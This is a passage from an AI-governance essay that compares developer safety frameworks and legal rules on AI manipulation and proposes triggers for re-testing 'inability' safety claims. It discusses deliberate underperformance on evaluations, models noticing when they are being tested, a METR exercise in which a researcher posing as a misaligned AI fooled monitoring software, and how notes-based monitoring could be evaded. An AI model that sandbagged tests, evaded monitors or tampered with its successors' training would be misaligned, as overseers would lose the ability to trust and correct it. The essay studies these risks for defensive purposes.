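Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a separate category of severe risk, which Flynn, King and Dragan announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls this level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

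"Over the course of interactions" could mean ten minutes or ten weeks, so the definition would cover a campaign. But the framework does not require a test that lasts as long as one.

The level concerns misuse, in which a person uses the model against other people. That person can keep track of the plan, so premise 2 fails for the harm the level describes. Google DeepMind addresses AI systems acting on their own under a separate level for stealth and situational awareness, which covers models that can get around basic oversight. An AI that spent weeks talking its developers out of their safety rules might reach that level, though the definition doesn't mention persuasion.

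Google DeepMind argues against very costly security for the weights of a model that reaches the manipulation level, partly because the harm would develop slowly and partly because society could defend itself. This assumes that someone would notice the harm while it is developing, but the four-month Reddit experiment suggests that people may not.

The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It fully reassesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities that the company believes could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, staff compare versions after each round of post-training (training that follows the main training run), using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size.

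This could miss a product team giving an existing model long-term memory, a change that matters a great deal for coherence. Adding memory involves no post-training, so nothing prompts the comparison. Google DeepMind partly allows for this by testing each model with the kinds of software that people will probably build around it, and by monitoring models after release. How much that helps depends on how well the testers guess what people will build.

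The framework's alert thresholds come closest to a shelf-life calculation. Google DeepMind sets them so that a model should trigger a warning before it can reach a critical level between assessments. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the threshold. But the framework doesn't specify the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level, or the rate of progress it assumes. The company may also move the threshold if a model crosses it but still seems, in the company's judgment, far from the critical level. An outsider would struggle to tell whether such a change was a sensible correction or a loosening of the company's own standard.

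*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, criticizes Google DeepMind for promising to involve outside experts "as needed" without saying when or what information they would get. The commentary welcomes the new "tracked" levels, which start precautions at a less severe level of harm. Google DeepMind has set these levels for weapons and stealth, but not for manipulation.

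Google DeepMind promises to review the whole framework at least once a year. It has published a new version every seven to nine months, according to the dates on its own version list.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon devotes fifteen pages to harmful manipulation, twelve to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and seven to cyberattacks. The manipulation section sets out threat models, assesses Argon against the capability level, describes how testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and covers testing by outside organisations.

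Google tests how much weapons and cyberattack misuse its safeguards cover and how well they resist attempts to get round them. Its report has no matching section for manipulation. Under the framework, a model that has reached neither a tracked nor a critical level needs no extra safeguards. Manipulation has only a critical level, so Google's case on it seems to rest on what the model can't do. Under weapons, the report also has a section on whether the model recognised the tests or underperformed on purpose. It has no such section under manipulation, though premise 4 depends on the same question.

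Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its tests of models for manipulation, including Gemini 3 Pro, on its single-session experiments with people. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation among the company's four main risk domains, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the manipulation level.

That conclusion is about how far one conversation moves people, so a later model could gain the ability to follow a plan for six weeks and still get the same score.

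Like Google, xAI tests for this risk. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation, along with weapons and cyberattacks.

### Anthropic's use of capability limits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has no threshold for AI that manipulates the public. Its four thresholds cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It treats manipulation mainly as something a misaligned model might do inside an AI company, for example by tampering with its successors' training or with the evidence about its own safety.

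For AI in high-stakes settings, Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. That argument "may initially be relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers would add monitoring, restrictions on what the AI can access, and evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive or manipulate. Anthropic thus expects that arguments from inability will stop being enough, but it gives no date or test score for when that will happen. It expects to follow its own recommendation but doesn't guarantee that it will.

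Anthropic's risk reports show the change over about a year. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) divided harms in much the same way as premise 1. It was strongly reassured about harms that would require "extended, high-reliability execution" and evading detection, but less reassured about harms that a single action could cause.

In February 2026, Anthropic's first full Risk Report relied directly on a limit to long-run ability. One of its main claims was that Anthropic's models had limited agentic capabilities and limited opaque reasoning, meaning reasoning that doesn't appear in the text a model writes while thinking. It supported this partly with a section headed "Limited capabilities in long-horizon software tasks". Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 made the same claim under the same heading. Both reports then discussed whether sandbagging could distort the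 evidence.

This is the closest any developer's published safety case comes to a coherence-limit argument. In the same month, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. The two positions are compatible, since serious sabotage might take months of work. But it is hard to support the claim that a model can't complete long tasks when the available tests are barely long enough to show where it starts to fail.

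Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview examined different abilities, including keeping secrets and acting carefully and decisively. Both matter to a manipulator, who has to hide a purpose for weeks and then choose when to act on it. In a summary of the case, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals" or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. The claim about deception is still a claim of inability, but the claim about goals concerns what the model is inclined to do and could be true even of a model able to run a campaign.

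By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk. It also had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest named model, according to OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). As claims that a model is incapable of harm weaken, the safety case has to rely more on safeguards, and Anthropic's had gaps. For example, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses one episode in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

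### When Anthropic must report again

Anthropic commits to a new Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones did. The rule for internal models would help with a coherence-limit argument, because a company's unreleased models are usually the first to exceed the limit the argument relies on.

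The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, so a company that tests long-run planning only occasionally could comply and still act months after its model gains the ability. Each report may also describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so just before the next report is due, a reader could be relying on facts seven months old. At the pace METR currently measures, time horizons grow almost fourfold in that time.

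These rules require an analysis, but nothing obliges Anthropic to withdraw a claim or a product when a measurement reaches a particular value. The rules also change often. Anthropic put five versions of the policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and it lists a refinement of the rule on individual models among the changes made in May. It publishes each change, so outsiders can at least see what it has altered.

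GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomed the reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside review is required only if a report both covers a model past the threshold for automated research and omits information a reviewer would consider important, or if a trust that oversees the company requests it. Anthropic has also invited some reviews that were not required.

### METR's reviews

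METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk claims several times. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on Opus 4.6 generally clear, but said more analysis would help in some places. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of the February Risk Report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. So an outside reviewer can get a company to correct its argument without having the power to block a release.

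The most relevant review, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October), considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

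METR's assessment is good evidence that inability arguments still held in mid-2026, at least for catastrophic harm, because METR had access to material that outsiders lack and openly criticized the company's other arguments. It is not evidence that models cannot carry out a romance fraud or a campaign against one employee, which require far less ability than a catastrophe does. It also gives reason to worry about more capable models, because the safety case relied mostly on the models' limits, and the other protections did not yet justify the same confidence. METR published the assessment about three months after the situation it covered, long enough for the best time horizon to grow 1.8-fold.

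METR had earlier tested some of those protections itself. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned AI, according to its June progress report (METR, 2026). The researcher needed modest effort to disable or fool the software that monitors for severe misbehaviour. But that software would have caught the plan almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

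In a long campaign, a system that depends on written notes to carry its plan from day to day also leaves a record of that plan. Better memory tools make the system more coherent, but also easier to catch if someone reads the notes. This protection would disappear if a model could keep its plan without writing it down, which is why Anthropic addresses opaque reasoning in its reports.

Another METR finding weakens any claim that rests on test scores. In a November 2026 note, METR researchers examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a situation looked fake. A six-week conversation with a simulated target would give a model many chances to notice that the target wasn't real.

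METR has also tried a report format that makes clear which period its claims cover. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI no longer tracks this risk, though it once did. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk. The company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion in 2024. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* criticises that rating for putting different results for the model's text and voice under one label.

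In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of risks it tracks. The new version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Slow manipulation fits the last requirement badly, although some of its harms, such as the loss of someone's savings, might be impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

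Those safeguards don't produce a measurement that could support or refute an inability claim.

The same document lists "long-range autonomy" as a research category. OpenAI defines it as a model's ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for a severe harm such as a cyberattack, deceiving people where necessary. This is close to the ability a model must lack for a coherence-limit argument to hold. But OpenAI studies research categories without setting a level at which it has to act.

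OpenAI's reassessment rules for its tracked risks are fairly broad, but they don't cover persuasion. They apply to every new frontier model, to agents that substantially advance what AI can do, even if only staff use them, and to significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model. A major new feature can count as such a change if it means the earlier report no longer applies. If the rules covered persuasion, this wording would suit premise 5 well, since it could include a new memory feature or harness.

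According to the commentary on *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a separate framework to meet their legal obligations. These separate frameworks matter because the European Union's rules cover manipulation even if a company's voluntary framework does not.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

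The Code requires signatories to assess their most capable models for four systemic risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. It also lists long-horizon planning among the abilities developers should consider as sources of risk. A campaign against a senior official would clearly fall within this definition, but an ordinary romance fraud probably would not unless it reached a great many people.

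A thorough assessment under the Code should therefore consider manipulation campaigns. But the Code, like the companies' own frameworks, sets no minimum length for a test, so a developer could satisfy its reference to several turns with a ten-minute chat.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most exact of these documents on updates. Before releasing a covered model, the developer carries out a full risk assessment and prepares a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what safety margin remains. It must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, so a developer that relied on a coherence limit would have to describe what would end that limit.

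The developer has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its explanation no longer holds. Such grounds include one of the stated conditions coming true, a serious incident, or a material change in the model's abilities through further training, new tools or more computing power during use. The developer has to finish the new assessment before releasing such a change. New research can also require an update if it shows that earlier tests were a poor guide to real use.

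Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months. A developer can skip the update if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if the developer will have a more capable model within a month, or if the model meets the Code's test for being at least as safe as one already assessed. The last exemption could miss a change in coherence, because a new model can look just as safe on all single-conversation tests while being able to follow a plan for three times as long.

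Developers also have to assess their overall framework at least every 12 months and run lighter tests during development at points they choose. They may define these points by time, by the amount of computing used in training, or by the tools a model can use. The Code therefore allows a schedule tied to time horizons but does not require one.

The full reports go to the AI Office, and the public may see only summaries, so outsiders can't easily check whether any developer has named a limit on long-run ability as one of its conditions.

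### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

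The quarterly summary is the only fixed interval here that is shorter than METR's current doubling time, but it would rarely cover manipulation. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. One of the listed routes to such harm is a model committing theft, including theft by false pretences, without meaningful human oversight. An AI running its own frauds could qualify in principle, but only if it could take more than $1 billion in one incident.

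New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a yearly review. Neither state specifies how long a manipulation test should last.

### Projecting a risk claim forward

Periodic testing leaves the risk between tests uncertain. In 2025, METR tried to address this by extending its conclusions to future models. In August, it assessed GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and concluded that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through self-improvement, sabotage of AI companies or uncontrolled copying. The margin seemed large enough for that conclusion to hold after modest further development. In November, METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and explicitly considered what OpenAI might develop over about the next six months if progress stayed close to trend. Neither assessment covered manipulation of the public.

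Time horizons grew faster than projected. At the rate estimated in the summer of 2025, a doubling every 4.4 months, the best time horizon would have grown from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 4.3 hours in three months and 7 hours in six. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and even the lower bound of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, exceeded the three-month projection. This is not quite a fair test of METR's claim, which concerned OpenAI's models, because Opus 4.6 came from Anthropic. But a safety case that applied this projection to the whole field would have underestimated the best time horizon by a factor of nearly three within one quarter.

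METR's conclusion about catastrophe seems to have held despite the error. No such catastrophe occurred in those six months, and in October 2026 METR still considered the limits of Anthropic's models the main reason for low risk. The harms it assessed were so far beyond the abilities of 2025 models that a threefold error didn't matter. A claim about an 84-hour campaign has a much smaller margin for error.

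The Code asks for a weaker version of the same exercise. Signatories estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has already reached. They can give a range of dates but have to explain their assumptions. Such an estimate would be at least as informative for a coherence-limit argument as another test score.

### How the intervals compare with one doubling

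The table shows how much the best time horizon would grow during each fixed interval if it kept doubling every 3.6 months.

| Commitment | Assesses manipulation? | Longest fixed interval | What else forces a new assessment or report | Growth over that interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, summaries on internal use | Only as part of a catastrophe | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | Nothing further for the summary | 1.8-fold |
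| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Only as part of misalignment | 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model; 30 days after finding an internal model significantly riskier | 3.2-fold |
| EU Code, Model Reports | Yes | 6 months, with exemptions | Material change, serious incident, or a stated condition coming true | 3.2-fold |
| EU Code, framework assessment | Yes | 12 months | Grounds to doubt the framework or the developer's compliance | 10-fold |
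| Google DeepMind, framework review | Yes | 12 months; none for individual models | First release; later gains that could undermine the earlier reasoning | 10-fold |
| OpenAI, framework review | Not since April 2025 | 12 months; none for individual models | New frontier model, major new agent, or significant change in how OpenAI offers a model | 10-fold |
| California and New York, framework reviews | Only as part of a catastrophe | 12 months | In California, a report with each new or substantially modified model | 10-fold |

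New releases will often trigger an assessment before the next scheduled one is due. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and its successor three months later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the successor as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. But an assessment triggered by a release covers only what the company has chosen to test. If the company tests only behavior within a single conversation, premise 3 would remain untested even if it assessed every new model.

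## Triggers and re-evaluation dates

A developer can close that gap by committing in advance to retest long-run coherence whenever a metric reaches a stated value or a stated event occurs. There is little guidance on which triggers to choose. Buhl and colleagues say more research is needed on when and how to update a safety case after deployment, and the AI Security Institute's template for inability arguments does not cover how to choose thresholds. But a developer can work out a trigger for a coherence limit from the campaign's required horizon, the doubling time and an honest estimate of how long it takes to respond to a worrying result or event.

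### Setting the trigger level

Suppose a developer's latest system reaches the trigger level today. A full evaluation takes E months (the evaluation lag), and if the result is bad, putting safeguards in place takes another R months. Meanwhile the developer goes on releasing better versions under the same claim, so the horizon keeps doubling every D months. Someone may also build a better harness, which multiplies the horizon by k. The claim holds throughout only if the horizon at the end of all this is no longer than H*, the campaign's required horizon. The highest safe trigger level is therefore

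trigger = H* / (k × 2^((E + R)/D))

A campaign that needs four weeks of full-time work has an H* of 160 hours. With E = 4, R = 2, D = 3.6 and k = 2, the trigger is about 25 hours, because 25 hours grows to 80 in six months and the better harness doubles that to 160. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, so these models have already passed the trigger, though they are about nine months away from 160 hours.

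The four months allow for a trial with people, including recruitment, ethical review, several weeks of conversation and analysis. A k of 2 corresponds to a harness that repairs half of the errors that would otherwise end a run. The two months for safeguards are a guess, and a developer should replace them with the time its last comparable change took.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The dates count from METR's 27 hours on 20 November 2026.

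| Assumption changed | Trigger | When the best public models reach it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 hours | November 2026 |
| Horizons double every 7 months | 44 hours | April 2027 |
| Horizons double every 2.2 months | 12 hours | September 2026 |
| Evaluation takes 1 month | 45 hours | February 2027 |
| Safeguards are ready in advance | 37 hours | January 2027 |
| No gain from later harnesses | 50 hours | February 2027 |
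| Later harnesses multiply the horizon by 4 | 13 hours | July 2026 |
| The developer checks only every three months | 14 hours | August 2026 |
| The campaign needs 84 hours | 13 hours | July 2026 |
| The claim is a success rate below 0.1%, not 50% | 2.5 hours | November 2025 |

At the current pace, 3.6 months of extra delay halves the trigger, as does doubling k or halving the length of the campaign. Infrequent testing also adds delay, because the formula assumes that somebody notices the crossing on the day it happens. A system tested once a quarter could cross the trigger the day after a test, and nobody would notice for three months.

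The last row matters most for an inability claim. Under the constant-hazard model, the 0.1% pass mark allows a horizon of a tenth of H*, or 16 hours in this example. With 16 hours in place of 160, the formula gives a trigger of 2.5 hours, which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed by November 2025. A logistic curve is far stricter, because a system with a ten-minute horizon would reach the 0.1% level on a 160-hour campaign. So even on the most favourable curve, a developer can make this claim only for systems well behind the best.

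All these levels assume the measured horizon is right, but it could be off by a factor of 2.3. If the measured horizon is 11 hours, the true one might be 25. A developer can allow for this by comparing the trigger with the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the central estimate. Under that rule, Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval reached 66 hours, would have set off the 25-hour trigger in February 2026.

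The doubling time may also change while the claim is in force. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's own contribution. But *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written when METR revised its estimates early in 2026, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The developer does not need to know in advance which is right if it recalculates the trigger with the latest doubling time whenever it renews the claim.

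A developer could also avoid the growth term by freezing the system and writing a new safety case for each successor. Only k would then matter, and the trigger would rise to 80 hours for a 50% success rate, or 8 hours for 0.1%. However, few commercial systems stay frozen for long.

### Triggers for each premise

A time horizon covers only premise 3. The other premises depend on people, products and the quality of the tests, so they need their own triggers.

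Aviation offers a model for connecting such measurements to an argument. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024), from NASA's Ames Research Center, uses the example of an aircraft that taxis itself, with a neural network estimating its position on the runway. Each safety indicator combines a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the amount of operation over which events are counted. Under one indicator, the aircraft may run off the side of the runway at most once in a million taxi operations. If a tenth of all taxiing happens at dusk on a wet runway in poor visibility, the allowance under those conditions is once in 100,000 operations. Every indicator is linked to particular claims or safeguards in the safety case, so engineers can tell from a bad reading which part to revise.

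Denney and Pai designed this system to catch "practical drift", in which operators relax one precaution to save time, nothing goes wrong, and they relax another. Their operation seems to work better than before, but the argument for its safety no longer holds. The same could happen with an AI assistant. A product team gives it memory between sessions for a few users, then for everyone, then lets it send reminders without a prompt. Customers are pleased and nobody reports any harm, but the version the developer tested could neither remember past sessions nor send unprompted reminders.

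Unlike an aircraft leaving the runway in the aviation example, manipulation often goes undiscovered, so a long period without reported incidents does little to support the claim.

| Premise | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The harm needs a campaign | A study or confirmed incident in which one conversation, or a few, brings about the harm | Withdraw the claim for that harm |
| 2. The AI must supply the coherence | A study or confirmed incident in which a person, a script or other software carries the plan for at least two weeks | Exclude that kind of help from the claim, or withdraw it |
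| 3. Coherence falls short | The horizon or a long-run benchmark score reaches its trigger level, or the developer trains the system further on long tasks | Start a full evaluation |
| 4. Tests drew out the full ability | Signs that the system underperforms on purpose | Discard the earlier results |
| 5. Nothing added later closes the gap | Memory between sessions, unprompted messages, a new harness or access to more accounts | Hold back the change until the system passes again |

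Some of these events have already happened. Romance-scam organisations supply the plan and the memory themselves, so a developer writing a safety case today would have to limit the claim to systems acting without a human accomplice. In the week-long WhatsApp experiment, an AI persuaded 46% of participants to install an app. The experiment was too short to count as a campaign, but its result should have prompted any developer making such a claim to re-evaluate it.

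For premise 3, software tasks shouldn't be the only measure. The developer could add a simulated six-week conversation with its own trigger, since nobody has yet established how a score on it relates to hours of work. Advertising can also be a trigger. If the developer tells customers that its new model stays on track for days, its safety team should have to explain why the claim of incoherence still holds.

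Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot, but there are tests for it. Dassanayake and colleagues describe one that adds random noise to a model's parameters. A model that lacks an ability should get steadily worse, but one that is hiding it often improves at first, because the noise disrupts the hiding before it damages the ability. Another test forces the model to vary its answers, which makes a consistent pattern of failure hard to keep up. METR warns that capable models may moderate their performance in evaluations, and it has improved its automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance. A positive result from any of these methods should invalidate the earlier scores entirely, because it doesn't show how much ability the model was hiding.

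### Why training compute is a poor trigger

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, looks like a convenient alternative. A developer can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it more easily than most other things. In September, Anthropic proposed measures for tracking the speed of AI development and called compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

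Such a trigger would miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records. These models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to figures that Anthropic released on 4 December and that Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figures include the later stages of training, and quotes the company as saying that many of the models used "considerably less". A reply to that post notes that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10^26, since Anthropic's statement covers only most of them.

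When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it called 10^26 operations a starting point for regulation. In June 2026, five months after the law took effect, it began recommending a threshold ten times lower. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), company co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed the change to the risk of missing capable models. If better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, the new threshold will also become outdated.

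Compute is a particularly bad guide to coherence because much of what makes an agent reliable over long tasks comes from reinforcement learning, which can greatly change a model without a very large training run. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a related measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on this measure and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

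Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Loss can also overstate progress. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in capabilities.

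Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning. That would be especially bad for a coherence-limit argument, because reinforcement learning is the stage that teaches models to finish long tasks. Some of the largest gains in coherence also need no training. For example, pinning a goal after every summary takes about 47 tokens, too few to show up in measurements of compute.

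A large training run is still a good reason to test a model. A small one is no reason to skip the test.

### A date, an event or both

Some safety cases apply only for a stated period. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches one claiming that a deployment would pose no unacceptable risk within its one-year lifetime. Such a limit can mean that the developer will withdraw or reassess the system after a year, or only that the analysis doesn't cover anything later. It protects people only if the developer has promised to act when the year ends.

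A one-year re-evaluation interval is also too long for a coherence limit. In November 2024, Balesni and colleagues wrote that the best public agents could do tasks that take a person up to 30 minutes. A year later, METR's highest estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, roughly five times as long. At the current pace, task length would grow tenfold in a year.

The successors of a system with a one-hour horizon would reach the 2.5-hour trigger in 4.8 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, and in 2.9 months if they double every 2.2. After a year at the current 3.6-month pace, their horizon would be ten hours, and a better harness could raise it to 20, past the 16 hours at which the claim becomes false. If the claim expired after three months, it would come up for re-evaluation at about the time the successors reached the trigger, even on the faster trend. Three months is shorter than most of the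 intervals that companies and legislators have chosen so far.

A fixed re-evaluation date applies even when nobody is paying attention. It leaves no room for argument, and a regulator can check whether it was met without seeing any test results. But if a memory feature launches the week after an assessment, a fixed date won't bring the next one forward. An event trigger can, provided someone runs the tests and reports what they find. Otherwise, a year without a trigger may mean only that nobody looked. Safety engineers use the term "shelf-ware" for a safety case that sits unread once the system is running, and Feakins and colleagues cite it in their criticism of AI safety cases.

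A developer should set both a re-evaluation date and trigger events, and let the claim lapse at whichever comes first. The date limits how long a trigger event can go unnoticed, and the events cover sudden changes before that date. Three months is a sensible default, with a shorter period if the system is already close to its trigger.

A full trial with people takes longer than three months, so it is more practical to renew the claim with quick tests and save the long trial for when a trigger fires. METR needs one to two weeks to measure a model's horizon, and a simulated six-week conversation could run in much less than six weeks.

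### What happens when the claim lapses

The response should depend on which trigger fired. The horizon trigger includes a buffer, so the developer can keep the system running for the four months of evaluation and two months of preparation that the formula allows. The other triggers have no buffer. If a model turns out to have been hiding its ability, the developer should restrict it at once, because nobody knows how far past the limit it already is.

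Restricting a system that talks to the public could mean switching off memory between sessions and stopping it from starting conversations. Restricting one used inside a company could mean keeping it away from staff who control model weights or monitoring. Barrett and colleagues' fictional robotics firm restricts its coding agent in a similar way. Such measures are far less disruptive than a full shutdown, so the person responsible is more likely to use them.

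That person should not run the product or depend on its revenue. A claim that lapses unless someone renews it gives the company a reason to finish the tests, while one that continues until someone withdraws it lets the product benefit from every delay.

An outside evaluator can make it harder to ignore a trigger. In its assessment of AI research at Anthropic in October, METR let the company remove confidential information but kept the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published on 5 November. A similar agreement would let an evaluator announce that a trigger had fired without revealing the test.

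A developer needs another argument ready before the coherence limit fails. Balesni and colleagues express the risk from a scheming AI as the product of three probabilities: that the system can scheme, that it will if it can, and that it causes an unacceptable outcome if it does. If a developer has put the chance that its system can run a campaign at 5%, that figure could be as high as 100% once the claim lapses, and the total risk could rise twentyfold unless something else reduces it. Balesni and colleagues caution that current methods would give poorly calibrated numbers, but the example shows roughly how large an increase in risk the new argument may have to offset.

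Dassanayake and colleagues offer two replacements. One is to argue that the system would not attempt manipulation, but they consider current methods for showing this largely insufficient. The other is control, meaning safeguards that work even if the system tries to cause harm. They suggest monitoring conversations for signs of manipulation, controlling how information passes between the AI and employees, and strengthening people's defences.

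Some of these safeguards can replace the coherence limit that the model no longer has. If the developer deletes an agent's notes every night and assigns it to different people each week, even a highly coherent model will struggle to pursue one target. The developer must also show that no other store of information, such as an email inbox, carries the plan from one session to the next. A claim based on these safeguards doesn't expire merely because models get better at long tasks, but the safeguards remove much of what makes an agent useful.

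Control arguments can also depend on the claim they are meant to replace. The AI Security Institute expects that safety cases for more capable systems will usually still rely on some claims about what the system cannot do. Monitoring an agent by reading its notes, for example, works only while the agent needs notes. If better coherence undermined the original claim, it may have undermined the monitoring too, so the developer should test the safeguards against the new model.

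### Cost, gaming and slow tests

Low triggers will cause some false alarms, but because horizons keep rising, most of these will simply be early. If a measurement is too high by a factor of 2.3, the alarm comes about four months too soon at the current pace, and the developer pays for a trial it would have needed within half a year anyway. To limit the expense, the developer can first repeat the automated test, which is cheap, and run a trial, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, only if the result holds up.

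When alarms are frequent, people stop taking them seriously. This is a reason to have a few triggers with definite consequences instead of a long list of things to consider.

Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety arguments into rigid standards because they think a safety case should adapt to its setting. A trigger avoids most of this problem if it only fixes when the developer must re-evaluate the safety case and leaves the conclusion open.

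Gaming is a more serious problem, because once a company names a metric, its staff have a reason to keep the number low. They could test with a weak harness, or divide a long task among several models and measure each one alone. Westover and Sheffield (2026) face a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they try to define which uses of compute a slowdown agreement should restrict. They want a definition that still works when companies reframe their activities to escape it, that experts can apply without much dispute, and that errs toward including too much.

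By those standards, a coherence trigger should cover the whole product as customers receive it, and any one of several tests should be enough to set it off. An outside evaluator could keep some of the tasks secret. The trigger would also benefit from a number that the developer doesn't control, such as the longest time horizon METR has measured for any public model. A competitor's progress is a good reason to check the developer's own system, though it doesn't prove that the system has improved. Commercial pressure slightly discourages a company from making its agent look forgetful to satisfy the safety team, since such an agent would be hard to sell.

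Tests can also fall behind the models. foxphilip notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check. In May 2026, METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody could have said with confidence whether a model had crossed a 25-hour trigger. The safest rule is to set the trigger at the calculated level or the longest horizon that tests can reliably measure, whichever is lower. A developer who wants a higher trigger would then have to pay for longer tasks.

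Testing a six-month manipulation campaign on real people takes at least six months, no matter how much money the developer spends. If the result arrives too late to describe the system in use, the developer should treat the claim as unproven and let it lapse.

### Released weights

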